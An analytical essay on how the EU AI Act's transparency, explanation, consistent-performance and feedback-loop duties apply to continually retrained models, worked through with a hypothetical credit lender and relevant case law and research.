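Authorities can demand the technical file, but a bank that buys a credit model has no general right to read it, and neither does an applicant the bank refuses. Three separate duties, all commonly called transparency, determine what they are entitled to know. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret and use a system's output. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them.

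| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Effect of learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployers | The instructions must state changes declared in advance, and their accuracy figures can go out of date |
| 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | People who talk to the system or see its content | Usually none |
| 86 | Deployer | People whom a decision harms | The deployer may have to explain a version that it no longer runs |

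Article 50 has applied since August 2026. Article 13 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 formally applies already, like the rest of Chapter IX, but will probably have little effect before that date.

### Notice that AI is involved

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, Article 50 sets four main duties. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless, in the case of text, someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it.

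None of these duties covers the credit model, which neither interacts with applicants nor generates content. Article 26(11) does cover it. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. A sentence on the lender's application form would be enough, and it would stay true however often the model is updated. Neither article requires the lender to announce a new version.

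An update can still affect the Article 50 duties. If a new version of a telephone assistant sounds human, its provider can no longer argue that it is obvious to callers that they are talking to a machine. A new version of an image generator may make the old marking harder to detect in its pictures, so the provider should test the marking again with each release.

### Instructions for a system that will change

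Article 13 requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, the human oversight measures and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The article makes no exception for a provider that deploys its own system, so the lender must write instructions for its own staff. The instructions matter more to a customer, so suppose a small bank also buys the lender's system and receives the same weekly updates.

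Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions to state any changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider pre-determined at the initial conformity assessment. The technical file describes these changes under point 2(f) of Annex IV, so the bank receives part of the lender's change plan. The instructions could state that a new version arrives every Monday, trained on three years of repayment outcomes. They could also state that its AUC will be at least 0.75 and that its error rates for good borrowers under and over 30 will differ by at most 7 percentage points. A statement that the model "is updated regularly" would leave out performance.

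The bank therefore learns in advance what may change, but Article 13 does not expressly require the lender to tell the bank when a change has happened. Point (e) requires the instructions to state how often maintenance takes place, including software updates. Article 20 requires a provider to inform deployers when it corrects, withdraws or disables a system that does not comply, but not when it makes a routine update to one that does.

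Routine updates can change a deployer's decisions. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. If a new version lowers most borderline scores by one percentage point, the bank will approve more people without having decided to relax its policy. Article 13(3)(b)(vii) requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output, and the bank can argue that this includes a shift in what a score of 8% means. A contract term requiring the provider to disclose such shifts would be safer. A useful release note would give the version number and the share of test applicants who moved across the bank's cut-off in each direction.

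The bank also needs current information for its fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to complete this assessment before first use, taking the provider's instructions into account, and to update it if it goes out of date.

### When a stated accuracy goes out of date

The instructions must give the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system and "which can be expected". The lender's AUC of 0.78 will always be true of the version it assessed in 2028. But if the AUC is 0.76 in 2030, instructions that give only the 0.78 no longer state correctly what to expect. They would still be correct if they also gave a minimum of 0.75 for the period after the assessment. The bank would reasonably want the current figure as well.

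That figure depends on how much history the provider includes. Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe three ways to calculate a running score: over everything since a fixed starting point, over a sliding window of recent cases, or with a forgetting mechanism that gives older cases less weight. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases for 100 weeks and then in 16% for 10 weeks. Its error rate is 10.5% over the whole period, 16% over the last 10 weeks, and 13.9% if each week counts for 90% as much as the week after it. All three figures are correct, so the instructions should state the method as well as the figure.

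Even the newest figure for a credit model is based on loans made a year earlier, so the instructions should give the dates of the loans used for each figure.

Article 13 does not specify when the provider must revise the instructions. Reissuing them every Monday would be pointless, because a typical weekly change in AUC is much smaller than the chance error in measuring it. The lender should revise them when a figure leaves the stated range, when performance for a group changes noticeably, or when it learns of a new circumstance that affects accuracy, such as a sharp rise in interest rates. Article 13(2) allows digital instructions, so the lender could put the current figures on a dated web page and leave the rest unchanged.

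### Whether Article 13 requires explainable models

Article 13(1) requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. On a strict reading, the provider must supply a model whose reasoning people can follow, or at least include a tool that explains its outputs. On a looser reading, the provider may sell an opaque model if it gives deployers adequate information about it.

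*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes between interpretable and explainable models. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled user to see how the inputs lead to the output, as with a short scoring formula. It is explainable if it comes with an automatically generated explanation. A neural network is not interpretable, but its provider can make it explainable by adding software that lists the factors behind each output.

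The wording gives the strict reading some support. Article 13(1) concerns how providers design and develop the system, and a manual cannot change a design. Article 14(4)(c) requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available "interpretation tools and methods". There is also a practical argument, which is that a deployer can hardly explain a decision under Article 86 if it cannot find out what influenced the score. (This argument is weaker than it looks, because Article 13(1) ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is not in that section.)

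Article 13(1) requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. Under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), the instructions must describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output "where applicable", which implies that some lawful high-risk systems have none. Writing about the draft Act, Gyevnar and colleagues argue that the law treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, while computer scientists tend to treat it as a property of the algorithm. They think it is a mistake to read the transparency requirements as engineering instructions or to equate legal transparency with explainability.

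They also caution on technical grounds that explanations produced after the fact can misrepresent how the model reached its output, and that different methods can give very different explanations of the same data. They cite Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to an explanation could excuse poor automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they cannot use.

The looser reading fits the text better, but what counts as "adequate information" has to depend on how the system is used. An engineer who gets a pressure alarm from a water network can check a gauge, so a well-tested opaque model may be enough. A loan officer has no similar way to check a credit model's output and has to give the applicant reasons, so an opaque credit model without a reliable explanation tool should fail Article 13 on either reading. Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to issue guidelines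 on applying Article 13, which could usefully include this distinction.

Retraining adds a problem that neither reading covers. Some explanation tools fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A tool fitted in 2028 would keep explaining the 2028 version of the credit model, however much the model had changed since. A provider that relies on such a tool should refit and test it with every release.

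### The right to an explanation, and the ruling in C-203/22

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

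The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the GDPR largely provides it for fully automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU Court of Justice interpreted in 2025 in Case C-203/22.

CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. According to the full judgment on the legal database BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to make it supply more. A second Austrian court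 then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

The Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

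The scoring company had to explain the phone operator's refusal because of the court's 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. That ruling held that a credit score is an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. In March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services to alert its members to the new judgment.

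Article 86 therefore matters most when an employee makes the decision and the score is only one consideration. The GDPR is also the better basis for people scored by older systems that are still exempt under Article 111(2).

### Refused in March, asking in September

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on 20 March 2029 because the model estimated her risk of default at 9%, above the 8% cut-off. On 21 September, she asks why she was refused. The lender has replaced the model 26 times since the refusal.

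The lender has to explain the March version. Article 86 refers to the decision the deployer took, the GDPR ruling refers to what the company actually applied, and no later version played any part in the refusal. If the lender ran her details through the September version, which might even approve her, and explained that result, it would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving a customer information that did not match the real assessment.

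Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, but the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs ran out the day before she asked, so finding out what happened in March may be hard. A lender that keeps its logs for two years and saves every version of the model can repeat the calculation. Generating the explanation at the time of the decision and saving it with the log entry is even simpler. A few hundred characters would hold the main reasons and one example of a change that would have led to approval. The small bank should insist that its vendor's software do this, because the bank owes its customers the explanation but the vendor holds the old versions.

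In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, all produced by "the same calculation rule", so that she could check the explanation. A model retrained weekly uses about 52 rules in such a year, so the lender could produce the list only by scoring everyone again with the March version. The Court of Justice did not require such a list.

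Now suppose that the September version would approve her. Let f_M and f_S stand for the March and September versions, and x_M and x_S for her details in those months. The change in her score has two parts:

f_S(x_S) − f_M(x_M) = [f_S(x_M) − f_M(x_M)] + [f_S(x_S) − f_S(x_M)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of her new circumstances. If her March details score 9.0% on the March version, and the September version gives 7.6% for her March details and 6.9% for her September details, the model accounts for 1.4 points of the fall and her circumstances for 0.7. The September version would have approved her on her March details.

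This does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Interest rates may have fallen, so 9.0% was a fair estimate in March and 7.6% is a fair one now, or the March version may have overestimated the risk of people like her. The lender could look for evidence by comparing the two versions on loans it made in March 2029, but it will not know how those turned out until March 2030.

Neither Article 86 nor the ruling seems to require the lender to tell her that she would now succeed, because both concern the original decision. If the lender calculates a new score for her, that score is probably personal data that she can ask to see. Telling her and inviting her to apply again would still be sensible.

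The lender should also date its explanation. "We would have approved you with €3,000 less debt" may be true only of the March version of the model. If she pays off €3,000 and applies again, the lender could still refuse her because a newer version gives more weight to debt. The lender could prevent some of the disappointment by telling her that the model has changed since then and that the example is no guarantee.

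### Measuring what a changing model relies on

Deployers and the people who oversee a system need a broader explanation that shows which inputs the model currently relies on. A common measure is permutation feature importance. An analyst shuffles the values of one input, such as income, across all cases and measures how much the model's error grows. If the error hardly changes, the model makes little use of income. The method needs a complete data set and a fixed model, which an online learner lacks. It suits scheduled retraining, where the lender can apply it to each weekly version.

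Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, adapted the measure to data streams. When a new case arrives with its true outcome, the program:

1. predicts the outcome with the current model
2. replaces the value of input j with the value from an earlier case and predicts again
3. subtracts the first error from the second
4. adds the difference to a running average
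5. stores the new case for later comparisons

The model then learns from the case. In symbols, let h_t be the current model, x_t the new case, y_t its outcome, and x_t′ the same case with input j replaced. Then

λ_t = |h_t(x_t′) − y_t| − |h_t(x_t) − y_t|

φ_t = (1 − α) φ_{t−1} + α λ_t

where φ_t is the estimated importance of input j and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old evidence fades. For example, suppose a borrower repaid (y = 0), the model had put the risk at 0.05, and it gives 0.12 with another person's income. Then λ is 0.07. If the importance of income was 0.030 and α is 0.01, the new estimate is 0.99 × 0.030 + 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0304.

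Fumagalli and colleagues first tested the method on fixed models, where they could compare it with ordinary permutation importance. They scaled the importances to between 0 and 1 and summed the differences over all inputs. The median total ranged from 0.010 on an artificial stream of 20,000 cases to 0.132 on about 45,000 cases of bank marketing data. The approximation is therefore good, though less so on some data.

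They then trained a model online on artificial data streams. After 10,000 cases, they changed the rule that determined the outcome from one based on salary and age to one based on education and age. The importance estimates adjusted quickly and stayed close to those the researchers calculated separately for fixed intervals. The model also relied on commission, an input that neither rule used, because commission depended on salary. An explanation that lists commission is correct about the model but could mislead someone who wants to know what drives the outcome.

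Their example from an electricity market shows why a deployer might want such figures. Drift changed which inputs the model relied on, but its accuracy did not visibly change. A deployer who received only accuracy reports would not have known that the model had changed.

### How fast to forget

A given α corresponds roughly to averaging over the last N cases, where α = 2/(N + 1). Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments, which correspond to windows of 1,999 to 199 cases. Suppose the true importance of an input jumps from 0.02 to 0.10. After 100 more cases, the estimate reaches about 0.071 with α = 0.01, but only 0.028 with α = 0.001. The larger α also produces more random variation in the estimate.

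The right value depends on the stream. For a water-network model that learns from a reading every second, 199 cases cover just over three minutes and 1,999 cover about 33 minutes. With either setting, the reported importances could swing between morning and evening only because water use changes. Averaging over a full day needs an α of about 0.00002, but the estimate would then be slow to reflect a real change. The provider could run two averages side by side, and the instructions should state the period each one covers.

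A second choice is whether the program draws replacement values evenly from all the cases it has seen or favours recent ones. In a test on the electricity data, the researchers swapped the values of the most important input with those of a random one. Drawing evenly from all earlier cases then gave skewed estimates, because it fed the model values from a distribution that no longer existed. The researchers recommend favouring recent cases when the inputs themselves may drift.

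The method has other limits. It needs true outcomes, so for a credit model it can measure importance only on borrowers from a year ago. When the model is changing, the running average includes evidence about earlier versions, and the possible bias grows as the model's predictions move further. Fumagalli and colleagues ran no experiments with human users, which they say the field needs. An importance averaged over thousands of cases does not explain any one of them, so it cannot satisfy an applicant's request under Article 86.

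Permutation importance also handles overlapping inputs poorly. If income and debt carry much of the same information, shuffling one increases the model's error only slightly, because the model can still use the other. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose income alone reduces a model's error by 0.04, debt alone by 0.06, and both together by 0.08. Income contributes 0.04 if it comes first and 0.02 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.03. Debt gets 0.05, and the two add up to the full 0.08.

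The drawback is the amount of computation, since 30 inputs have more than a billion possible combinations. The SAGE method estimates Shapley-based importances by sampling, but *iSAGE* (2023) shows that SAGE's scores are wrong if the model or the data changes during the calculation. One remedy is to store a window of recent cases and repeat the whole calculation on the latest model. iSAGE, the incremental version, instead updates the estimate as each case arrives, without starting again. Like iPFI, it describes the model as a whole.

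### Explaining the drift itself

Feature importance shows that a model has changed, but a deployer may also want to know what changed in the world. Drift alarms do not provide this information. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, points out that a detector often needs to find only one drifting input to raise an alarm, while an explanation has to cover the other drifting inputs too.

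The simplest explanations of drift compare each input before and after the change, for example with side-by-side histograms. These can produce a long list of changed inputs, most of which changed for the same reason. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020), in *Analysis of Drifting Features*, separate inputs that induce the drift from those that only change with them. If a rise in the minimum wage increases applicants' incomes, the ratio of loan to income falls, because the lender calculates it from income. Income induces the drift here, so a notice to deployers could mention only the change in income.

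Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, turn the problem of explaining drift into the more familiar one of explaining a model. One way is to train a second model to tell old records from new ones and then check which inputs it uses. If it cannot tell them apart, there is little drift to explain. Finding concept drift requires records that include the outcomes, so a lender would again have to wait a year for them.

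An explanation can also use examples. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder and Hammer (2020) describe drift through typical cases and the changes that would make an old case look like a new one. They hoped this would help people understand why a model had to change and make them more willing to accept models that keep learning.

*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) presents the method closest to a refused applicant's concerns. It sorts cases into groups, finds one change for each group that would reverse the model's output, and tracks both the groups and the changes over time. Suppose that in March a typical group of refused young renters needed €200 more monthly income for approval, and in September a similar group needs €350 more. If their incomes are the same as before, the model has become stricter with them. If their incomes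 have fallen by €150 and the income needed for approval is unchanged, only the applicants have changed. The lender could publish such figures for a few large groups every quarter, which would give people some warning before they act on an explanation from an older version of the model.

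## Consistent performance and feedback loops

Article 15 covers how well a high-risk system must work, which good documentation and explanations don't guarantee. Paragraph 1 (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act defines neither consistent performance nor "lifecycle".

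The comparison of the credit model's performance should cover all 520 weekly versions. Article 15 refers to the lifecycle of the system, and the lender's system legally stays the same until someone substantially modifies it. Giving each version its own lifecycle would wrongly mean that the model only had to perform consistently for seven days at a time.

### Three meanings of "consistently"

Nolte and colleagues consider low variance as a possible meaning of "consistent" performance, which would require a system's metrics to stay roughly constant. A water-network model whose weekly error rate stays between 9% and 11% would be consistent, and one whose rate swings between 2% and 18% would not, even if both average 10%. Taken literally, this reading also treats improvement as inconsistency, so a lender that raised its model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.82 would fall short of the requirement.

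On another reading, the metrics can change as long as they do not cross a declared limit, such as the AUC floor of 0.75 in the lender's change plan. On a third reading, the system must keep working about equally well for different groups, such as younger and older borrowers. Nolte and colleagues discuss accuracy for each group as well as overall.

The three can conflict when the population changes. In the earlier example, the under-30s make up a fifth of good borrowers. The model wrongly flags 14% of them and 9% of the rest, which is 10% overall. Suppose the lender has promised to keep the overall rate of wrong flags to at most 12% and the gap between the two groups to at most 7 percentage points. It then starts advertising at universities, and the under-30s grow to half of good borrowers.

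| Situation | Under 30 / rest | Overall | Constant at 10%? | At most 12%? | Gap at most 7 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the assessment | 14% / 9% | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More young borrowers, same model | 14% / 9% | 11.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained to restore 10% overall | 14% / 6% | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrained to close the gap | 14% / 14% | 14% | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, the model treats every borrower as before, but the overall error rate rises because more borrowers belong to the group with the higher rate. The lender can bring the overall rate back down by making fewer mistakes about older borrowers, but this widens the gap between the groups. Making more mistakes about older borrowers would close the gap without benefiting either group.

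The reading based on a declared limit fits the Act best. Article 43(4) lets providers declare changes in performance in advance, which would be pointless if performance had to stay constant. But the lender should also set a limit for each large group, or good results for a growing majority could hide worsening results for a minority. A limit of 15% for each age group would permit the case in the third row, where no good borrower is worse off. The overall limit would still rule out the case in the fourth.

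Official guidance may take a while. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements for high-risk systems to later guidelines. The German project for CEN's planned standard on accuracy, EN 18229-4, began only on 4 August 2026.

### The duty to control feedback loops

Article 15(4) has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must develop them to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations (feedback loops). The provider must also address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

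The Act does not define bias. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a law student's thesis, quotes a description from the Commission's impact assessment for the Act: systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, such as favouring "one arbitrary group of users over others". Under that description, the disadvantaged group need not be one that discrimination law protects.

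Nolte and colleagues take the rule to cover only online learners. The wider reading of "continue to learn" would also cover models retrained on a schedule, like the lender's. Both readings leave out frozen models, although their outputs can also change their future inputs. For example, if a credit bureau records every refusal and a frozen model treats recent refusals as a sign of risk, one refusal makes the next more likely at every lender that uses the model.

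The provider of such a model may still breach Article 15(1), as Nolte and colleagues note. The first sentence of Article 15(4) could also apply, because it requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

The most obvious feedback loop in credit scoring arises because no one sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) illustrates it with a bank much like the lender, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in fields including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

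Suppose 200 of the lender's 2,000 weekly applicants have recently moved from abroad and have short credit histories. If they got loans, 5% of them would default, but the model predicts 12%. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender refuses them all. It therefore gets no repayment data from them that could correct the prediction, and the model may still predict 12% after 520 versions.

Retraining tends to correct a model that is too optimistic about a group, but not one that is too pessimistic. If the model predicted a 5% default rate for a group that defaults at 12%, the lender would approve its members, lose money, and start retraining the model on their defaults a year later.

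The lender's other tests would not reveal the problem. The model's AUC comes only from approved applicants, so it could stay at 0.78 for years. The limit on the age gap has a worse flaw, because the lender can't calculate how often the model wrongly flags good borrowers without knowing which flagged applicants would have repaid. It can learn this from loans it made by its previous method, but once the model refuses everyone it flags, the lender gets no new outcomes for them.

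*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studies this problem in real consumer-lending data. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications but received only 19.7% of the funded loans. The paper also estimates outcomes for refused applicants from those of funded applicants. A model that used such estimates achieved a higher AUC than every model that used only the funded applicants.

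Extrapolation works if refused applicants behave like approved applicants with similar details. The lender has approved no recent arrivals, so it would have to extrapolate from people with quite different histories. The model may have got to 12% by the same kind of extrapolation.

Another method uses differences between human decision-makers. If applicants are assigned to loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient, the loans that only the lenient officers would approve show whether applicants whom the strict ones would reject repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested this by simulating ten officers on 10,459 home-loan applications whose outcomes were all known. The method can't help a lender that leaves every decision to one model.

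### Approving a few applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random and wait. If the lender approves 2% of the recent arrivals, it makes four such loans a week, or 208 a year, and about ten end in default. The standard error of the estimated default rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 208) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to expose an error of 7 points. If the model's 12% were right, the lender would expect 25 defaults, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. The drawback is the delay, since the lender has the full year's outcomes only two years after the trial starts.

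These 208 loans are 0.4% of the 52,000 that the lender makes in a year, so they would have little effect on an ordinary training run. Each represents 50 applicants, so the lender should give it 50 times the normal weight, a method called inverse propensity weighting. This also multiplies the effect of a single unlucky default by 50.

The lender doesn't know in advance which group it has misjudged, so the trial has to cover all 1,000 weekly refusals. Approving 2% of them means 1,040 loans a year, 208 to recent arrivals and 832 to others. Suppose the lender earns €400 on a repaid loan and loses €3,600 on a default. It then breaks even at a default risk of 10%. If the others default at 14%, each loan to them loses €160 on average, while each loan to a recent arrival earns €200. The trial then costs about €92,000 a year. Approving all 10,400 recent arrivals refused each year would then earn about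 €2.1 million a year. If the model had been right about everyone, the trial would have cost about €150,000 a year and found no error.

The trial could also harm some borrowers. Of the 832 others, about 116 would default, and they could end up with debts and a damaged credit record in a trial that mostly benefits other people. EU consumer-credit law also limits how much risk the lender can take, because it generally allows a loan only if the borrower is likely to repay it.

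Another objection is that chance would decide between two applicants with identical details. This seems less serious, because without the trial the lender would refuse both. But the lender should log each random draw, or it won't be able to explain its decisions truthfully.

The lender can reduce the harm by approving more applicants just above the cut-off and none with the highest predicted risk, but it would then learn nothing about errors in its predictions for those highest-risk applicants. Smaller loans would also cost less, but someone who repays €1,000 might not be able to repay €15,000.

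Article 15(4) does not mention random trials, and in some fields they would be unacceptable. A hospital, for example, can't switch off alarms for randomly chosen patients to see who needed them. For a lender, a small trial with a cap on losses is probably the best evidence that it has reduced the risk "as far as possible". The lender should describe the trial in its technical documentation, because it affects who gets a loan. A lender that decides against a trial should at least look for groups it almost never approves.

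### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who looks risky, which makes a default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its own use:

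θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. If the lender retrains a stable model on the data that results from using it, the model stays the same.

Repeated retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Let ε measure how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change, and let β be the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

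ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result. The condition requires that people respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining never settles because one of the assumptions fails.

A lender might, for example, give all applicants the same risk estimate θ and set its interest rate accordingly, so that the true default rate is 4% + 0.2θ. With squared-error loss, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.2. Starting from an estimate of 4%, retraining gives 4.8%, then 4.96%, and the estimates approach 5%. If ε were 1.2, the estimates would be 4%, 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and they would keep rising.

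The stable estimate of 5% is correct, but the lender's estimate caused one of those five percentage points by raising the interest rate. A model can therefore be accurate and consistent while causing some borrowers to default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any available model, when each model's loss is measured on the data that its own use would produce. Steady metrics under Article 15(1) therefore do not prove that a provider has dealt with feedback loops under Article 15(4).

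### Cut-offs, gaming and poisoned data

The convergence condition assumes that small changes in a model have small effects. Cut-offs break this assumption, because a tiny change in a score can turn a refusal into an approval. Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

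In a toy example from the literature, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts ½ or less, and 0 whenever it predicts more. If a provider retrains only on the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo prove that a weaker kind of stability is always achievable with a "no-regret" algorithm, an online learning method whose average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The stable solution is a mixture of the algorithm's past versions, from which the provider picks one at random for each prediction. In the toy example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, which settle towards 0.5.

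A longer training window can thus dampen a feedback loop, but it slows the response to real drift. The mixture is unattractive for credit decisions because two identical applicants could get different answers depending on which version of the model the lender drew. Perdomo and colleagues' original theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, which is not true if interest rates or the job market change as well.

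Applicants may also change their details to get a better score. For example, someone might close a few credit lines to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction.

Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. For example, fraudsters could take out many small loans under similar profiles and repay them all until the model rates that profile as low-risk, then default on large ones. Unlike a frozen model, one that keeps learning still needs protection from poisoned data after development, for as long as it learns.

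### Decisions that direct where data is collected

In other systems, data exists for everyone, but the system's outputs affect how much of it people collect. For example, two districts might each have 100 offences a month, with police recording 20% of them in the district with extra patrols and 10% in the other. If the extra patrols start in district A, the records will show 20 offences there and 10 in district B. A model that sends extra patrols wherever more crime is recorded will keep sending them to district A, even if its parameters never change.

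Lum and Isaac studied this kind of loop in 2016 by running PredPol, a predictive policing algorithm, on data from Oakland, California. Deman reports that the algorithm targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Race was not an input, and the disparity grew as the loop repeated. The study was a simulation based on police records, so it is good evidence of the mechanism but does not measure the effect of a system in use.

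According to Deman, who draws on a 2021 Amnesty International report, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a self-learning algorithm that the tax authorities introduced in 2013 to detect errors and fraud in applications. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some families fell into poverty, and some parents lost custody of their children. Because the system was opaque, the families could not understand the decisions or exercise their rights.

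Deman presents the case as an example of discrimination, not of a feedback loop, so it is only weak evidence about loops. Such a system could still develop one if officials mostly investigated families with high scores and then trained the model on what they found. They would find more errors among non-Dutch families simply because they checked more of them.

Officials can test for this by checking a random sample of applications regardless of score. That is easier to justify than random lending, because a check takes only a little of an honest family's time. A similar system would probably be high-risk today under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers eligibility for essential public benefits.

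### Using sensitive data to find bias

To test whether a model underrates an ethnic group, the lender has to know which applicants belong to it. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex and nationality are not special categories, so the lender needs no special permission for its age-gap test.

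The EU's 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which allows the use of special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions feedback loops, "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The amendments did not postpone Chapter I, which contains Article 4a, so the lender can already use the article to prepare for 2027.

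Six conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it
- no other party receives or can access the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
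- its records explain why it needed the data

The deletion rule suits a single audit better than a model that changes every week. If the lender corrects a bias in May and deletes the data, it may be unable to tell whether June's retraining has brought the bias back. It also needs to keep each borrower's ethnic origin for at least a year, until the outcome is known. The lender could sensibly treat each year's random loans as a separate test and delete each borrower's entry once it has used the outcome. The next year's borrowers then provide new data.

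Because of the ban on sharing, the small bank that buys the lender's system may not send the lender data on its customers' ethnic origin, even though the lender retrains the model. The bank can run the test itself and send only aggregate results, such as the finding that the model overestimates one group's risk by 7 points.

Article 4a(2) states that it creates no duty to look for bias, so the bank can decline to test. The lender does have that duty under Article 10(2), because it is the provider of a high-risk system. If an ethnic minority makes up a tenth of its 1,040 random loans, the lender gets 104 outcomes a year for that group. With a true default rate of 5%, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the lender could detect an error of 7 points from one year's data, but probably not one of 3. Without the random loans, it might not discover that it was wrongly refusing an entire group,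 even if it knew every applicant's ethnic origin.

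## Detecting that a deployed model has become worse

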